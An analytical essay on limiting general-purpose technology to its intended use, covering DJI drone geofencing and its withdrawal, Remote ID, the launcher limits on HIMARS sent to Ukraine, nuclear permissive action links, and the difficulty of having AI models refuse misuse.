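# Restricting general-purpose technology to its intended use: drones, export-controlled hardware and AI models

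## Why a general capability is hard to limit to one purpose

Purpose restriction means building a technical limit into a product so that it serves only its intended uses. Makers of drones, machine tools, satellite receivers, computer chips and AI models have all tried it, some because the law required it and others because they did not want their products used in wars or crimes. The measures vary widely. They include a map of airports stored in a drone, a speed above which a navigation receiver stops working, and training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model. All of them face much the same difficulty, which a small camera drone can illustrate.

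A roofer can use a drone to look for broken tiles on a house, a smuggler can use the same drone to learn the layout of a prison yard, and a soldier can hang a grenade under it. Prisons in England and Wales recorded 1,497 drone incidents in the year to March 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *New measures to tackle prison drones, drugs and boost employment* (2026). NPR (2023) described troops in Ukraine dropping small explosives from consumer drones that cost about $2,000 or less, usually made by the Chinese company DJI.

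The drone operates in almost the same way on all three flights. Its motors keep it in the air, a receiver works out its position from satellite signals, and a camera sends pictures to the pilot. The roof and prison flights differ in their coordinates, but even these can mislead, because a prison might hire the roofer to inspect a leaking roof. The grenade flight carries extra weight, but a lamp or a packet of medicine could weigh the same. The pilot's intention and what happens on the ground afterwards distinguish the flights, and no sensor on board records either.

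### Purpose and its proxies

Flight, computation and the use of language are general capabilities, meaning that each serves many purposes through the same operations. Products with such capabilities usually have a dual use, a term with two senses. *Dual-use export controls*, the European Union's official summary of its rules on EUR-Lex, applies the term to goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, applies it to research that can do good, as in healthcare, or harm, as in making weapons. These senses overlap, but some harmful uses are not military, such as dropping drugs into a prison yard by drone.

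A device cannot detect the purpose it is used for, so a restriction has to be based on a proxy, an observable feature that tends to correlate with purpose, such as place, speed, user or topic. Drone no-fly zones, for instance, are based on place.

Law can limit a technology to one purpose somewhat better than engineering can, because officials, unlike a circuit board, can demand papers, interview people and prosecute liars. An export control is a law requiring a licence to send listed goods or technology abroad, often depending on who will use them and for what. EU exporters must tell the authorities the end user, the destination country and the end use, and they need permission even for unlisted dual-use goods intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* (2019), the official guide to the American rules, lists five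 questions for exporters to answer: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it and what else they do.

Yet the law also relies on proxies. An applicant who wants the licence declares the end use, and the item's classification depends on its parts. In *Dual-Use Export Classifications*, a student law journal article, Green (2025) objects that a satellite that monitors coral reefs and one that watches a rival's nuclear sites can fall under the same heading and need the same application, which takes 40 to 90 days. Green would sort exports by end use instead, but would judge end use by other, perhaps better, proxies: how the product processes data, what certificates it holds and how easily a buyer could convert it.

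A declaration that is true at the time of sale can also become false later. Diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a place or user its licence does not cover, is the reason some governments want AI chips that can report their location. DJI had a similar problem after it announced in April 2022 that it would stop selling to Ukraine and Russia. Its drones kept arriving from other countries, where anyone could buy them in a shop. The company told NPR that it could not influence how people use all its products "once they leave our control".

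Control of an AI model after sale depends on who holds its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. A hosted model runs on its supplier's servers, and users reach it over a network. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it and change it, including by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Some suppliers of hosted models also sell fine-tuning as a service. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall published weights, and that users can remove safeguards far more easily from an open-weight model than from a hosted one.

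### Two arguments against the attempt

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hackers' congress, the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) argued against such limits by comparing wheels with cars. Bank robbers escape in wheeled vehicles, but no legislator would ask for a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. The same legislator might well ban hands-free phones from cars, because a car without a phone is still a car. As a rule of thumb, removing a feature from a specialised product doesn't ruin it. Doctorow objected that lawmakers apply this rule to computers, which resemble cars but are general-purpose, like wheels.

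Computers are hard to limit to one purpose because programs as different as a spreadsheet and a game are both long sequences of the same few elementary instructions, in a different order. No component can be removed to disable only the spreadsheet. A manufacturer who wants to block one program must leave the whole machine intact and add another program that monitors what the owner does and intervenes. Doctorow calls the product "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". One of Doctorow's examples is Sony, which put software on 6 million music CDs to stop people from reading the sound files and designed it to hide from the computer's owner.

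Doctorow could also point to the history of copy protection. In the floppy-disk era, software companies tried to prevent copying with deliberate defects in the disks, plug-in keys and manuals too bulky to photocopy. These measures kept honest buyers from making backups and took up a scarce socket on their machines, but they did not hinder pirates, because an expert somewhere would defeat the protection and circulate a clean copy. It is debatable how far this history applies to other technologies. Copying is an extreme case because a single success anywhere supplies everyone, as it would with a file of model weights. Drones are different because each new user has to buy and alter one separately.

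The talk also assumed that owners physically have their machines. EFF-Austin's *Not a war on computing*, a reply to it from a Texan digital-rights group, predicted that storage and heavy processing would move to suppliers' computers in the cloud. Much of AI now works that way, and a supplier who runs the machine can refuse a request without installing anything on the customer's laptop.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that even a perfectly obedient model could not refuse the right requests, because it usually has no access to the facts that make a request harmful. Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful link or file. A phishing email might say that a project deadline is near and ask the reader to open an attachment, as ordinary emails between colleagues often do. The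 harm is in the attachment, which the person asking for the text does not need to show the model. "Phishing emails are just regular emails", they write, so a model could avoid ever writing one only by refusing to write emails at all.

They find the same pattern in homework, where the model cannot tell whether an essay question comes from a teacher's assignment, and in disinformation, where a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading frame afterwards. They allow exceptions for content that is wrong however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They first included sexual images made without the subject's consent. A reader pointed out that a model cannot verify consent, so they corrected the essay to say that a model can avoid such images only by refusing all intimate imagery. Many developers accept that restriction. It burdens legitimate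 users, but much less than a refusal to write emails would, so the same lack of context can justify a ban in one field and not in another.

Narayanan and Kapoor's biological example has held up less well. In 2024 they played down the danger of models explaining how to make pathogens, arguing that the information was already online and the laboratory work was the hard part. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Answering the wrong person could therefore do more harm than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested, but that person is no easier to recognise, since, as they say, most of the questions such a person would ask are general questions about synthetic biology.

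Cullen O'Keefe responded to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (May 2024), accepting several of their points but rejecting the blanket rule. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, and that finding the right place takes case-by-case judgement. The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is not useless. They want the main defences against misuse to be elsewhere, such as in email scanners.

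### The case for narrow design

Engineers can also avoid building a general product. Cawthorne and Devos (2020) argue for this approach to drones, or unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), in *Capability caution in UAV design*. They object to the industry's habit of selling drones as neutral "platforms" that can carry anything, while taking little responsibility for what customers attach. They call for "capability caution", which means setting well-reasoned limits on what a machine can do while it is still being designed.

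They offer designers five principles. The first is to consider the context of use and design for that one job. The second is to consider privacy, including when choosing sensors. The third is to consider jobs and human skills when deciding what work to leave to people. The fourth is to consider safety, security and misuse by fixing upper limits on payload, range, weight, speed and territory. The fifth is to consider the future, including the less desirable drones that a design may make easier to build. They concede that there may be no design that prevents all misuse, and aim to make misuse as difficult as possible.

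One worked example is a drone designed to carry urgent blood samples from the Danish island of Ærø to the town of Svendborg, 25 km away and mostly over water. Its 85-gram payload consists of two 10-millilitre samples, the regulation packaging and a temperature logger. The motor starts only when a sample of the right shape is in the bay, and the software keeps the drone inside approved corridors. The designers chose not to adapt it for one-kilogram blood bags or the 140 km route between Copenhagen and Odense, although they could have.

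An 85-gram payload limit prevents every pilot from carrying heavy loads, so it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's purpose. Part of Doctorow's argument doesn't apply to it, because a designer can gradually reduce a drone's payload but has no comparable quantity to reduce for "spreadsheets" on a general-purpose computer. The evidence for this approach is limited, since in 2020 the aircraft was a proposal with a prototype under construction. The paper demonstrates a way of designing but provides little information about how well the drone would resist someone determined to abuse it.

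Narrow design also has considerable drawbacks, as Cawthorne and Devos acknowledge. One standard drone made in large numbers costs less than a family of specialized ones, and developing several configurations may take longer. Pilots have less control over where and how they fly, and some of the responsibility shifts from them to the engineers. Narrow design also restricts harmless improvisation along with harmful uses. Cawthorne and Devos define misuse as any use the engineer did not plan, good or bad, and give the example of someone turning a drone into a fan on a hot day. A smuggler can still avoid the restrictions by buying an ordinary drone instead of the Danish one. The drawbacks would be even greater for a general-purpose AI model, because customers pay mostly for its breadth.

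### False alarms and overlap

A supplier who keeps the product general has to tell uses apart as they occur, and when hostile uses are rare, even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose people use a product 1,000,000 times, and 100 of those uses are hostile. A check that catches 99% of the hostile uses and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 legitimate ones will raise 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real.

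In general, if a share *p* of uses is hostile, and the check flags a share *s* of hostile uses and a share *f* of legitimate ones, then the share of alarms that are real is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, this share depends almost entirely on *f*. To make half the alarms real in this example, the supplier would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in a hundred to about one in ten thousand.

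The other remedy is to screen fewer uses. Suppose that all 100 hostile uses fall among 10,000 that take place near sensitive sites, and that the supplier checks only those:

| Uses screened (illustrative) | Hostile | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |

The check is no more accurate in the second row. Selecting by place, a crude proxy for hostile use, had already concentrated the hostile uses before the check began. Whether the false alarms are tolerable depends on how the supplier responds to them. If a clerk just glances at a log, 9,999 false alarms are a nuisance and add to payroll. If each alarm grounds an aircraft or cuts off a customer, the supplier blocks about a hundred legitimate uses for every hostile one.

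A better check can help separate hostile from legitimate uses, but only to the extent that they produce different observations. For example, a check might record only whether a flight looks ordinary or odd. If 90% of legitimate flights and 40% of hostile flights look ordinary, flagging the odd ones wrongly stops 10% of legitimate flights and misses 40% of hostile ones, so the two error rates add up to 50%. Flagging every flight or none gives a sum of 100%, and no rule based only on this record can get the sum below 50%.

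For each possible observation, the check either flags it, wrongly stopping the share of legitimate uses that look that way, or passes it, missing the share of hostile uses that look that way. Either choice adds at least the smaller of the two shares to the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates. The smaller shares, added over all observations, give the overlap between the two kinds of use (here 40% plus 10%), so the two error rates can never sum to less than that. In the phishing case, the text of good and bad emails overlaps almost entirely, so the sum is close to 100%, the same as for flagging emails at random. The 99% check in the first example was therefore a generous assumption, since its error rates sum to 2%, which is possible only where hostile and legitimate uses hardly resemble each other.

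New observations can change this limit, such as where the link in the email leads, who the customer is, or what the same account did last week. Without them, more computing power or a better algorithm will not help the check get past it.

### Prevention, detection and four kinds of owner

Detecting misuse is easier than preventing it, mainly because much of that extra information arrives late. Prevention requires judging a single act immediately. An investigator can review an account's hundreds of requests and, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, may have the finished attack as evidence of what the requests were for. The risk of losing an account or being prosecuted may also deter some people. Drone smugglers risk prosecution too, and ABC News' *12 charged with allegedly using drones to smuggle contraband into prisons* (2026) describes an alleged conspiracy reaching into 10 American federal prisons.

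Detection also has drawbacks. It comes after the harm, so it is acceptable for spam but useless against a grenade. It requires someone who can keep records, and nobody else sees what people ask an open-weight model on their own computers. The records also cover everyone, and whoever holds them can abuse them. Doctorow recalls a school district near Philadelphia that gave pupils laptops with remote-surveillance software and used it to photograph the pupils thousands of times, both at school and at home. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor found almost no reliable public evidence of how well AI companies' monitoring worked.

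The effect of these restrictions depends heavily on who owns the product. A careful owner knows the rules and would follow them anyway, so a restriction prevents little harm and can get in the way. For example, an airport's bird-scaring crew that is allowed to fly a drone over the runway must first get the drone's no-fly limit lifted.

A careless owner means no harm but forgets, or never read the manual. Weak barriers work well against carelessness because the owner isn't trying to get around them. For example, the Danish drone will not start without its blood sample, so a nurse who forgot to load the sample can't send the drone off empty.

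A determined owner will spend time and money to get the forbidden use. Bengio and colleagues distinguish such people from other users of open-weight models. Many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and taking a dangerous model off the main download sites deters many casual wrongdoers, but a motivated one can find a copy elsewhere. Software weakens this distinction because once one expert has defeated a protection and packaged the result, as happened with the floppy disks, people without skill or patience can use it.

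A state has engineers, budgets and buyers in third countries, and if a supplier refuses it one product, it can commission another. Ukraine acquired large numbers of commercial drones for the Army of Drones programme. NPR reported that when the drones' short range and vulnerability to jamming became a problem, a private group helping Ukraine's military began working with Western companies on models that fly further and stay up longer. Russia bought military drones from Iran for its attacks and kept using DJI drones for surveillance.

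## Geofencing: keeping drones out of chosen places

Geofencing compares a device's position with a map of zones and limits what the device can do inside or outside them. DJI, which has about 70% of the world drone market, introduced it in 2013 to keep its drones away from airports, and later from prisons, power plants and other sensitive sites. Pilots with a good reason to fly there could unlock many of the zones. Between January 2024 and January 2025, the company replaced the flight blocks with warnings across Europe and the United States, and its former head of policy publicly objected.

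### How DJI's system worked

A camera drone already carries a satellite receiver, and DJI's software used the receiver's position to enforce the zones, as Leswing (2015) explained in *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore*. Before take-off, the software compared the position with a stored map, and the motors would not start if the drone was inside a blocked zone. The software kept checking the position during the flight, and the app warned the pilot when the drone came close to a zone. According to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, a drone that kept flying towards the boundary would automatically slow down and then hover.

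Not every zone was a block. Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, describe four types:

| Zone | What happened | How a pilot could fly there |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A message in the app | By carrying on |
| Enhanced Warning | A message and a block | By overriding the block in the app |
| Authorization | A message and a block | By overriding it from a verified DJI account |
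| Restricted | A message and a block | By applying to DJI for an unlock |

Airport zones also limited how high drones could fly. Inside an inner circle, whose radius depended on the airport, a drone could not fly at all. For up to a mile outside the circle, it could fly under a ceiling that started at 20 metres and rose outwards at 15 degrees, to a maximum of 500 metres. The ceiling was about 47 metres high at a distance of 100 metres from the circle. American rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet (122 metres), so beyond about 380 metres from the circle the software let drones fly higher than the law did.

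To verify an account in 2015, a pilot registered a phone number and a credit card. Investigators can use these details to identify the pilot, and having to register makes a careless pilot stop and think, but the details don't show what a flight is for. To fly in a Restricted Zone, a pilot also had to apply to DJI. In Hollister's interview *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying*, Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said that a person had to review every application and that the company tried to answer within an hour.

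### What the system depended on

Geofencing worked only if the drone had an accurate position. If the position was missing, the software had nothing to compare with the map, and if it was wrong, the software checked the wrong place.

Geofencing also depended on accurate maps. DJI drew its airport zones from an international template, which did not always match the official airspace of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. In Tampa, Florida, Wallace and colleagues found that the warning circles around three downtown heliports were only a tenth of a mile in radius and were not always centred on the landing pad, so a drone pilot could get close to a helicopter before any message appeared. In 2018 DJI refined its maps by adding "bow tie" shapes to protect the approaches to runways, a change the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association welcomed in *Study finds drones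 flying into danger*.

Temporary zones, such as those around wildfires, were harder to handle because they could not be included in a map stored in advance. The app had to download them, and Welsh conceded that this limited the share of pilots who would receive them. Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, report that manufacturers across the industry load permanent restrictions in advance, but that authorities have few means of enforcing restrictions they announce at short notice.

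Finally, geofencing depended on owners leaving the software alone, and some did not want to. AFOSI's *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch* describes a man who was sentenced to four months in jail after flying a drone over Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. His devices contained messages about software hacks for drone altitude limits. He had also searched for the rules on flying there, so he would have learned little from a warning.

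### From airport zones to warnings

DJI began geofencing airports in 2013, when anyone could buy and fly a drone and few countries had rules for them. It added more zones after one of its drones crashed on the White House lawn in 2015. That November it announced a new system, called GEO, with self-service unlocking and live data on temporary restrictions, such as those over stadiums and forest fires. Senator Chuck Schumer had already introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in America, but it stalled. GEO entered public beta in January 2016 (Schroth, 2016, *DJI releases public beta of GEO*). In July, DroneLife (2016) described automatic wildfire updates meant to protect firefighting aircraft.

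DJI began the withdrawal in Europe in January 2024, when it switched to official maps and warnings in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June. DJI (2025) then announced the same change for the United States from 13 January 2025, with the remaining EU countries to follow that month. Former Restricted Zones became Enhanced Warning Zones based on FAA data, and pilots could ignore the alerts.

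Some commentators suspected a political motive, since the US government was threatening to ban DJI's new products. But the change had begun in Europe a year earlier, which counts against that explanation. DJI denied any link in a second post that week and gave its own reasons.

DJI said the change would improve accuracy, since pilots would now see the airspace as the FAA defines it. It also argued that aviation law holds the pilot responsible for where an aircraft goes, and Welsh pointed out that a Cessna does not stop its pilot from flying anywhere. DJI's other argument was that the authorities now had a better tool in Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies the drone.

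The remaining reason was the burden on legitimate users, and this was DJI's strongest argument. Welsh estimated that about half of urban areas in the United States lie inside controlled airspace. A roofer there could get the FAA's permission in moments through an automated service, then miss the permitted time slot while waiting for DJI's permission. Police and fire crews had the same problem and less time to spare. Wayne Baker, who runs DJI's work with public safety agencies, said that they met restrictions daily or weekly, and gave the example of a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather. A special programme for these agencies helped, but crews could still be blocked if they moved to another area or changed logins. Colorado state guidance, *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, included a model letter for agencies to send to the company.

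Hollister asked whether anyone had died or been hurt because of a delay. Baker had no documented case, but he thought it reasonable to infer that delays had reduced some victims' chances. DJI also had its own interest, since Welsh said the work of reviewing applications had been "growing exponentially". He said saving money was never the focus, though.

DJI's claim that GEO had always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool" was less convincing. In 2015 the company had told the public that its drones would "by default, not fly into or take off in" sensitive places, and preventing a drone from taking off goes beyond education.

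### The critics' reply

Brendan Schulman, the former DJI policy chief who led the development of GEO, called the withdrawal a remarkable shift in safety strategy. He expected it to have the largest effect among pilots who know least about airspace. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes him as writing that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety". Schulman was well placed to know, but he was defending a system he had built, and the quoted statement does not identify the evidence.

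A former member of a counter-drone team wrote in Commercial UAV News that the team had dozens of times detected DJI drones and controllers switching on and off inside airspace it was protecting. The pilots were restarting them because they could not work out why the motors would not start. The delay gave police time to find the pilots and explain the rules before anything took off. The writer also insisted that the zones had never really prevented a flight, since a pilot could apply for an unlock or get around the block. However, a restriction that pilots can bypass can still delay a careless one.

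Hollister asked DJI why it didn't at least keep the blocks around the most sensitive places, such as the White House and nuclear power stations. Few roofers need to fly there, so DJI's argument about delays hardly applies. Welsh said the company had considered this and decided that even a short list would take responsibility away from the pilot. Baker added that the people who run military bases fence them, and carmakers have no part in it. Welsh and Baker were arguing about who should be responsible for keeping drones out, and neither denied that a block at those sites would stop some careless flights.

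### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, four days before the American change took effect, a man launched a DJI drone from the top floor of a Santa Monica car park to look at the damage from the Palisades Fire. His lawyer later said that he wanted to know whether a friend's house was still standing. The FAA had banned drones from the area. He flew the drone at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it. It then hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting aircraft on loan from Quebec with two crew on board, and made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the left wing. These details come from the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025).

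The crew landed safely. Other firefighting aircraft stayed out of the air for half an hour, and the Super Scooper was out of service for four days. In September a judge sentenced the drone's pilot to two weeks in prison and ordered him to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025).

DJI's old geofencing system was still running when the drone took off, although the company announced its new policy within days of the flight. The pilot's lawyers said that he had relied on DJI's geofencing and that it had failed, according to PetaPixel's *Drone Pilot Who Flew Into Firefighting Airplane Attempts to Avoid Prison* (2025).

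Welsh said DJI had placed a zone over the fires that pilots could unlock themselves, because fire crews fly drones too. He argued that a block they could not unlock might have grounded the fire crews' drones while missing those flown by sightseers, since only drones with an internet connection would have received it. It is not publicly known whether the drone that damaged the aircraft had downloaded the zone, or whether its pilot saw a warning and dismissed it. The FBI found no evidence that the pilot meant to hit the aircraft, according to Newsday's *Man agrees to plead guilty for flying drone that damaged firefighting aircraft* (2025).

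The pilot was therefore much like the careless owners geofencing is best suited to stopping, yet it did not stop him. This failure is evidence against temporary zones with easy overrides, but much weaker evidence against a permanent block around an airport, which a drone can store months in advance.

Other pilots flew over the fires too. NBC 7 San Diego's *Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires* reported 168 drone incursions over the Palisades and Eaton fires within days, all before DJI's change. California's fire agency had counted a total of 125 over wildfires from 2018 to 2024. The Palisades and Eaton fires burned on the edge of a huge city and drew worldwide attention, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether geofencing was getting weaker. It is also unknown how many more pilots would have flown over the fires without any zones.

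### What the measurements show

The best public measurements come from Tampa, where Wallace and colleagues put a radio receiver on a commercial building for 19 days in early 2018. The receiver picked up the signals between DJI drones and their controllers, and the team compared 258 usable detections with DJI's map:

| Zone type | Detections inside | Share of all detections |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0 | 0% |
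| Authorization | 2 | 0.8% |
| Enhanced Warning | 129 | 50% |
| Warning | 227 | 88% |

Some flights appear in more than one row because the zones overlap. Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing works only if it restricts the flight in some way, and that pilots who just have to acknowledge a message tend to fly anyway. If they are right, the January 2025 change matters a good deal, because it converted zones of the type that had no detections into the type that had 129.

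The figures don't fully support that conclusion. The receiver recorded only pilots who flew and missed any who read the warning and decided not to, so the 50% is not the share of pilots who ignored a warning. The 50% also depends on how much of the city the Enhanced Warning Zones covered. Few people may have wanted to fly in the Restricted Zones anyway, which could explain the zero. Even so, the contrast is what one would expect if the blocks worked, and it fits what the counter-drone team saw.

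Geofencing alone did not make airports safe. In Tampa, four drones entered the international airport's controlled airspace, which extended beyond DJI's strictest zones. According to AOPA, *Three Case Studies on Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Near Midair Collisions* (Wallace, Winter and colleagues, 2023) identified 24 occasions around Dallas-Fort Worth between August 2018 and July 2021 when a drone and a crewed aircraft came within 500 feet of each other. The data covered nearly 460,000 drone flights, so this happened about once in every 19,000. Geofencing was in force throughout, so these figures can't be compared with a period without it.

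No public study appears to have measured incursions before and after DJI withdrew the blocks. DJI said in January 2025 that there was "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe, but published no figures with the statement. ASSURE is a group of universities that does research for the FAA. Its *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) says that the effect in the United States was unknown, because the data ended before the change, but that incursions would probably increase around airports, prisons and other protected sites. A follow-up project, *Analyze Drone Traffic*, collected data until December 2025. Its public summary reports that a significant share of flights still exceeded the height limits near airports, but does not estimate how much the end of geofencing contributed.

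### Remote ID as a substitute

DJI's argument relied heavily on Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and location while it flies. Remote ID helps the authorities find a pilot but does not block any flights, so it replaces prevention with detection. Its value depends on how many drones transmit and whether anyone monitors the broadcasts.

In April 2025, neither condition was close to being met in the United States. According to ASSURE, 207,665 of the 415,095 drones registered for commercial and other non-recreational use had Remote ID, as did 139,166 of the 456,169 recreational registrations. The combined share was about 40%. Receivers had a maximum range of roughly ten miles, and no national network connected them. Most flights lasted less than 35 minutes, which left little time to send an officer.

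Another gap is that the FAA does not require Remote ID for drones under 250 grams, and the drone that hit the Super Scooper was in that class. DJI told Hollister that it did not know whether the drone had been broadcasting. DJI had given the FBI the buyer's email address and shipping details.

Even when a drone transmits properly, observers can't tell from its signal why it is there. During a VIP visit to Indianapolis in July 2024, the FAA closed the surrounding airspace out to five nautical miles, and ASSURE's receivers still detected two drones inside. One had a clear view of the protected site, and the researchers suspected that the police were flying it. The other had a poor view, which worried them slightly more. They could not confirm who was flying either drone. They had the same problem near the airport at Terre Haute, Indiana, where they could match only 121 of 376 flights to an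 automated authorisation. The rest might have been illegal or had another kind of permit.

The FAA told NBC 7 San Diego that it does not require manufacturers to include geofencing, and Welsh said that no regulator had taken a position on DJI's blocks. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2019/945, which sets product standards for drones, requires "geo-awareness" in most consumer models above 250 grams. This means the drone must hold zone data and warn its pilot, but does not have to stop. The United Kingdom introduced its own product classes on 1 January 2026, with remote identification for most newly sold drones in them.

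### Where place is a good proxy

A geofence works best around a fixed place where almost nobody has a legitimate reason to fly, such as a runway. The drone can store the zone for years without a connection, and the block keeps few roofers or fire crews from their work. Most of the people it stops had not thought about aircraft. For them, a warning is a poor substitute for a block, at least if the Tampa figures are a fair guide.

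Geofencing hinders legitimate users more as the zones spread over cities, where most of the flights it blocks are permitted work, and in emergencies, when the people with the best reason to fly have the least time to wait. DJI's staff could tell legitimate flights from others only by reading applications one at a time. That may be why the company dropped the whole system, although its stated reasons do not explain very well why it also removed the block over the White House.

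DJI and its critics agree that geofencing was always going to be poor at stopping a determined pilot. Even a geofence that nobody tampers with does nothing to prevent harm in places where drones are allowed to fly, such as filming through a bedroom window or dropping a grenade.

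## Controlling what a vehicle or launcher carries

Some suppliers have tried to control what a machine carries as well as where it goes. With payload authentication, a vehicle or launcher checks that whatever is attached to it is an approved item. This can work well when the load needs something from the machine, as a guided missile does, but it does very little to stop the machine from carrying a load that only has to be lifted.

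### How the check works

The platform (the aircraft, vehicle or launcher) requests an identification code from the attached item. The item sends the code, often from a chip that its maker installed, and the platform checks it against the codes it accepts. If the code is wrong or missing, the platform withholds electrical power, data or the release signal. Some printers reject unrecognized ink cartridges in much the same way.

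The check works only to the extent that the item needs what the platform withholds. A guided missile has to receive its target's coordinates before launch. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the electronic devices that load coordinates into American rockets and shells in Task & Purpose's *US reportedly made sure HIMARS given to Ukraine couldn’t fire long-range missiles*. A launcher that does not recognise a missile can prevent its launch by withholding the coordinates or the command to fire.

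A grenade dropped from a drone needs no coordinates or power because it falls under gravity. Requesting identification from the payload would not distinguish a grenade from a bag of medicine, since neither would respond.

The Danish blood-sample drone avoids part of this problem by starting only when an approved load is on board. That suits an aircraft with one job, but a camera drone usually flies with nothing attached, so its maker has no approved load to require.

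Even a perfect check would only identify the item. An approved missile can hit a permitted target or a forbidden one, so the type of missile is another proxy for purpose.

### The rocket launchers sent to Ukraine

The best-known recent case is HIMARS, the High Mobility Artillery Rocket System, a truck-mounted launcher that the United States began supplying to Ukraine in 2022. It can fire either guided rockets with a range of about 70 km or the Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS), a ballistic missile with a range of up to 300 km. Both come in pods that are the same size and look the same from the outside. In May 2022, President Biden said that the United States would not send Ukraine rocket systems that could strike into Russia.

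That December the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had altered the launchers so they could not fire ATACMS. The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* noted that the change was also meant to prevent Ukraine from firing any such missiles it got from another country. By then the Pentagon had delivered or promised 38 launchers. American officials told the Journal that the alteration reduced the risk of a wider war with Moscow. Some of them also feared that Ukraine might break its promise not to hit Russian territory with American weapons.

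The Pentagon would not discuss the launchers' configuration or tell Task & Purpose whether such an alteration was possible. A Ukrainian military official doubted that it was, citing technical reasons. The War Zone could not establish whether the change was in the software or the hardware, or how easily anyone could undo it. Cancian guessed that the limit was instead a ban on coordinates inside Russia. The public evidence for the alteration consists of statements by unnamed officials to one newspaper.

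Cancian also called the alteration "a non-issue", because Washington was not giving Ukraine any ATACMS. Eight other countries, including Poland, Romania and Greece, had the missile but needed American approval to pass it on, so the alteration would have mattered mainly if one of them had broken its agreement with Washington.

The limit also had a drawback, because a missile's range is only a rough guide to its target. The United States accepted attacks on Russian forces in occupied Ukraine, including Crimea, but some of the best targets there were beyond the reach of the shorter-range rockets. An altered launcher would have prevented these permitted attacks as well as the forbidden ones. Phillip Karber, a national security analyst, argued in Task & Purpose that Ukraine could promise to use ATACMS only within a defined part of its own territory. It could then have attacked ships and airfields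 in Crimea without threatening Russia.

The alteration also could not keep Ukraine from striking Russia by other means. On the day of the Journal's report, Russia's defence ministry said that Ukraine had attacked two air bases hundreds of miles inside the country with converted Soviet-era drones. The United States wanted only to keep American weapons out of such attacks, and the alteration may have helped.

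The howitzers that the United States sent to Ukraine from April 2022 arrived without satellite navigation or onboard computers, and Ukraine soon fitted its own systems, according to the German broadcaster DW. By May, howitzers using Ukrainian software were helping to stop a Russian river crossing. Ukraine had a working weapon to improve, since a howitzer without a computer still fires, although less accurately. By contrast, a launcher that rejects a missile gives its owner much less to start from. Leaving out the parts may still have served its purpose, since one American worry was that Russia would capture and study them.

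Gustav Gressel of the European Council on Foreign Relations told DW that the United States could reverse the limits on HIMARS if it chose to. Washington then changed its policy, sending ATACMS with a range of about 160 km in October 2023 and the 300 km version the following spring, according to ABC News' *Ukraine uses long-range missiles secretly provided by US to hit Russian-held areas*. Ukraine first used the longer-range missiles in April 2024, against an airfield in Crimea.

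If the Journal's report was right, the United States had probably undone the alteration by then. But the officials who confirmed the deliveries mentioned no change to the launchers, and Ukraine also had similar launchers from Britain, Germany and France. The new missiles came on the condition that Ukraine use them only inside its own territory. Washington had stopped limiting range to control where Ukraine could strike, and was relying on the promise that some of its officials had doubted in 2022.

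### Authorising the use of nuclear weapons

Since the 1960s, nuclear weapons have had a stricter control called a permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon until they enter the right code. Unlike payload authentication, which checks what the weapon is, the link checks for permission to use it.

President Kennedy ordered such devices for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands in June 1962. The order and the advice behind it are in The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Many of the weapons were in Europe, some of them assigned to allied forces. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four possible aims for a lock, in order of difficulty:

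1. To stop a single deranged person from using a weapon.
2. To meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. To prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat.
4. To make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it.

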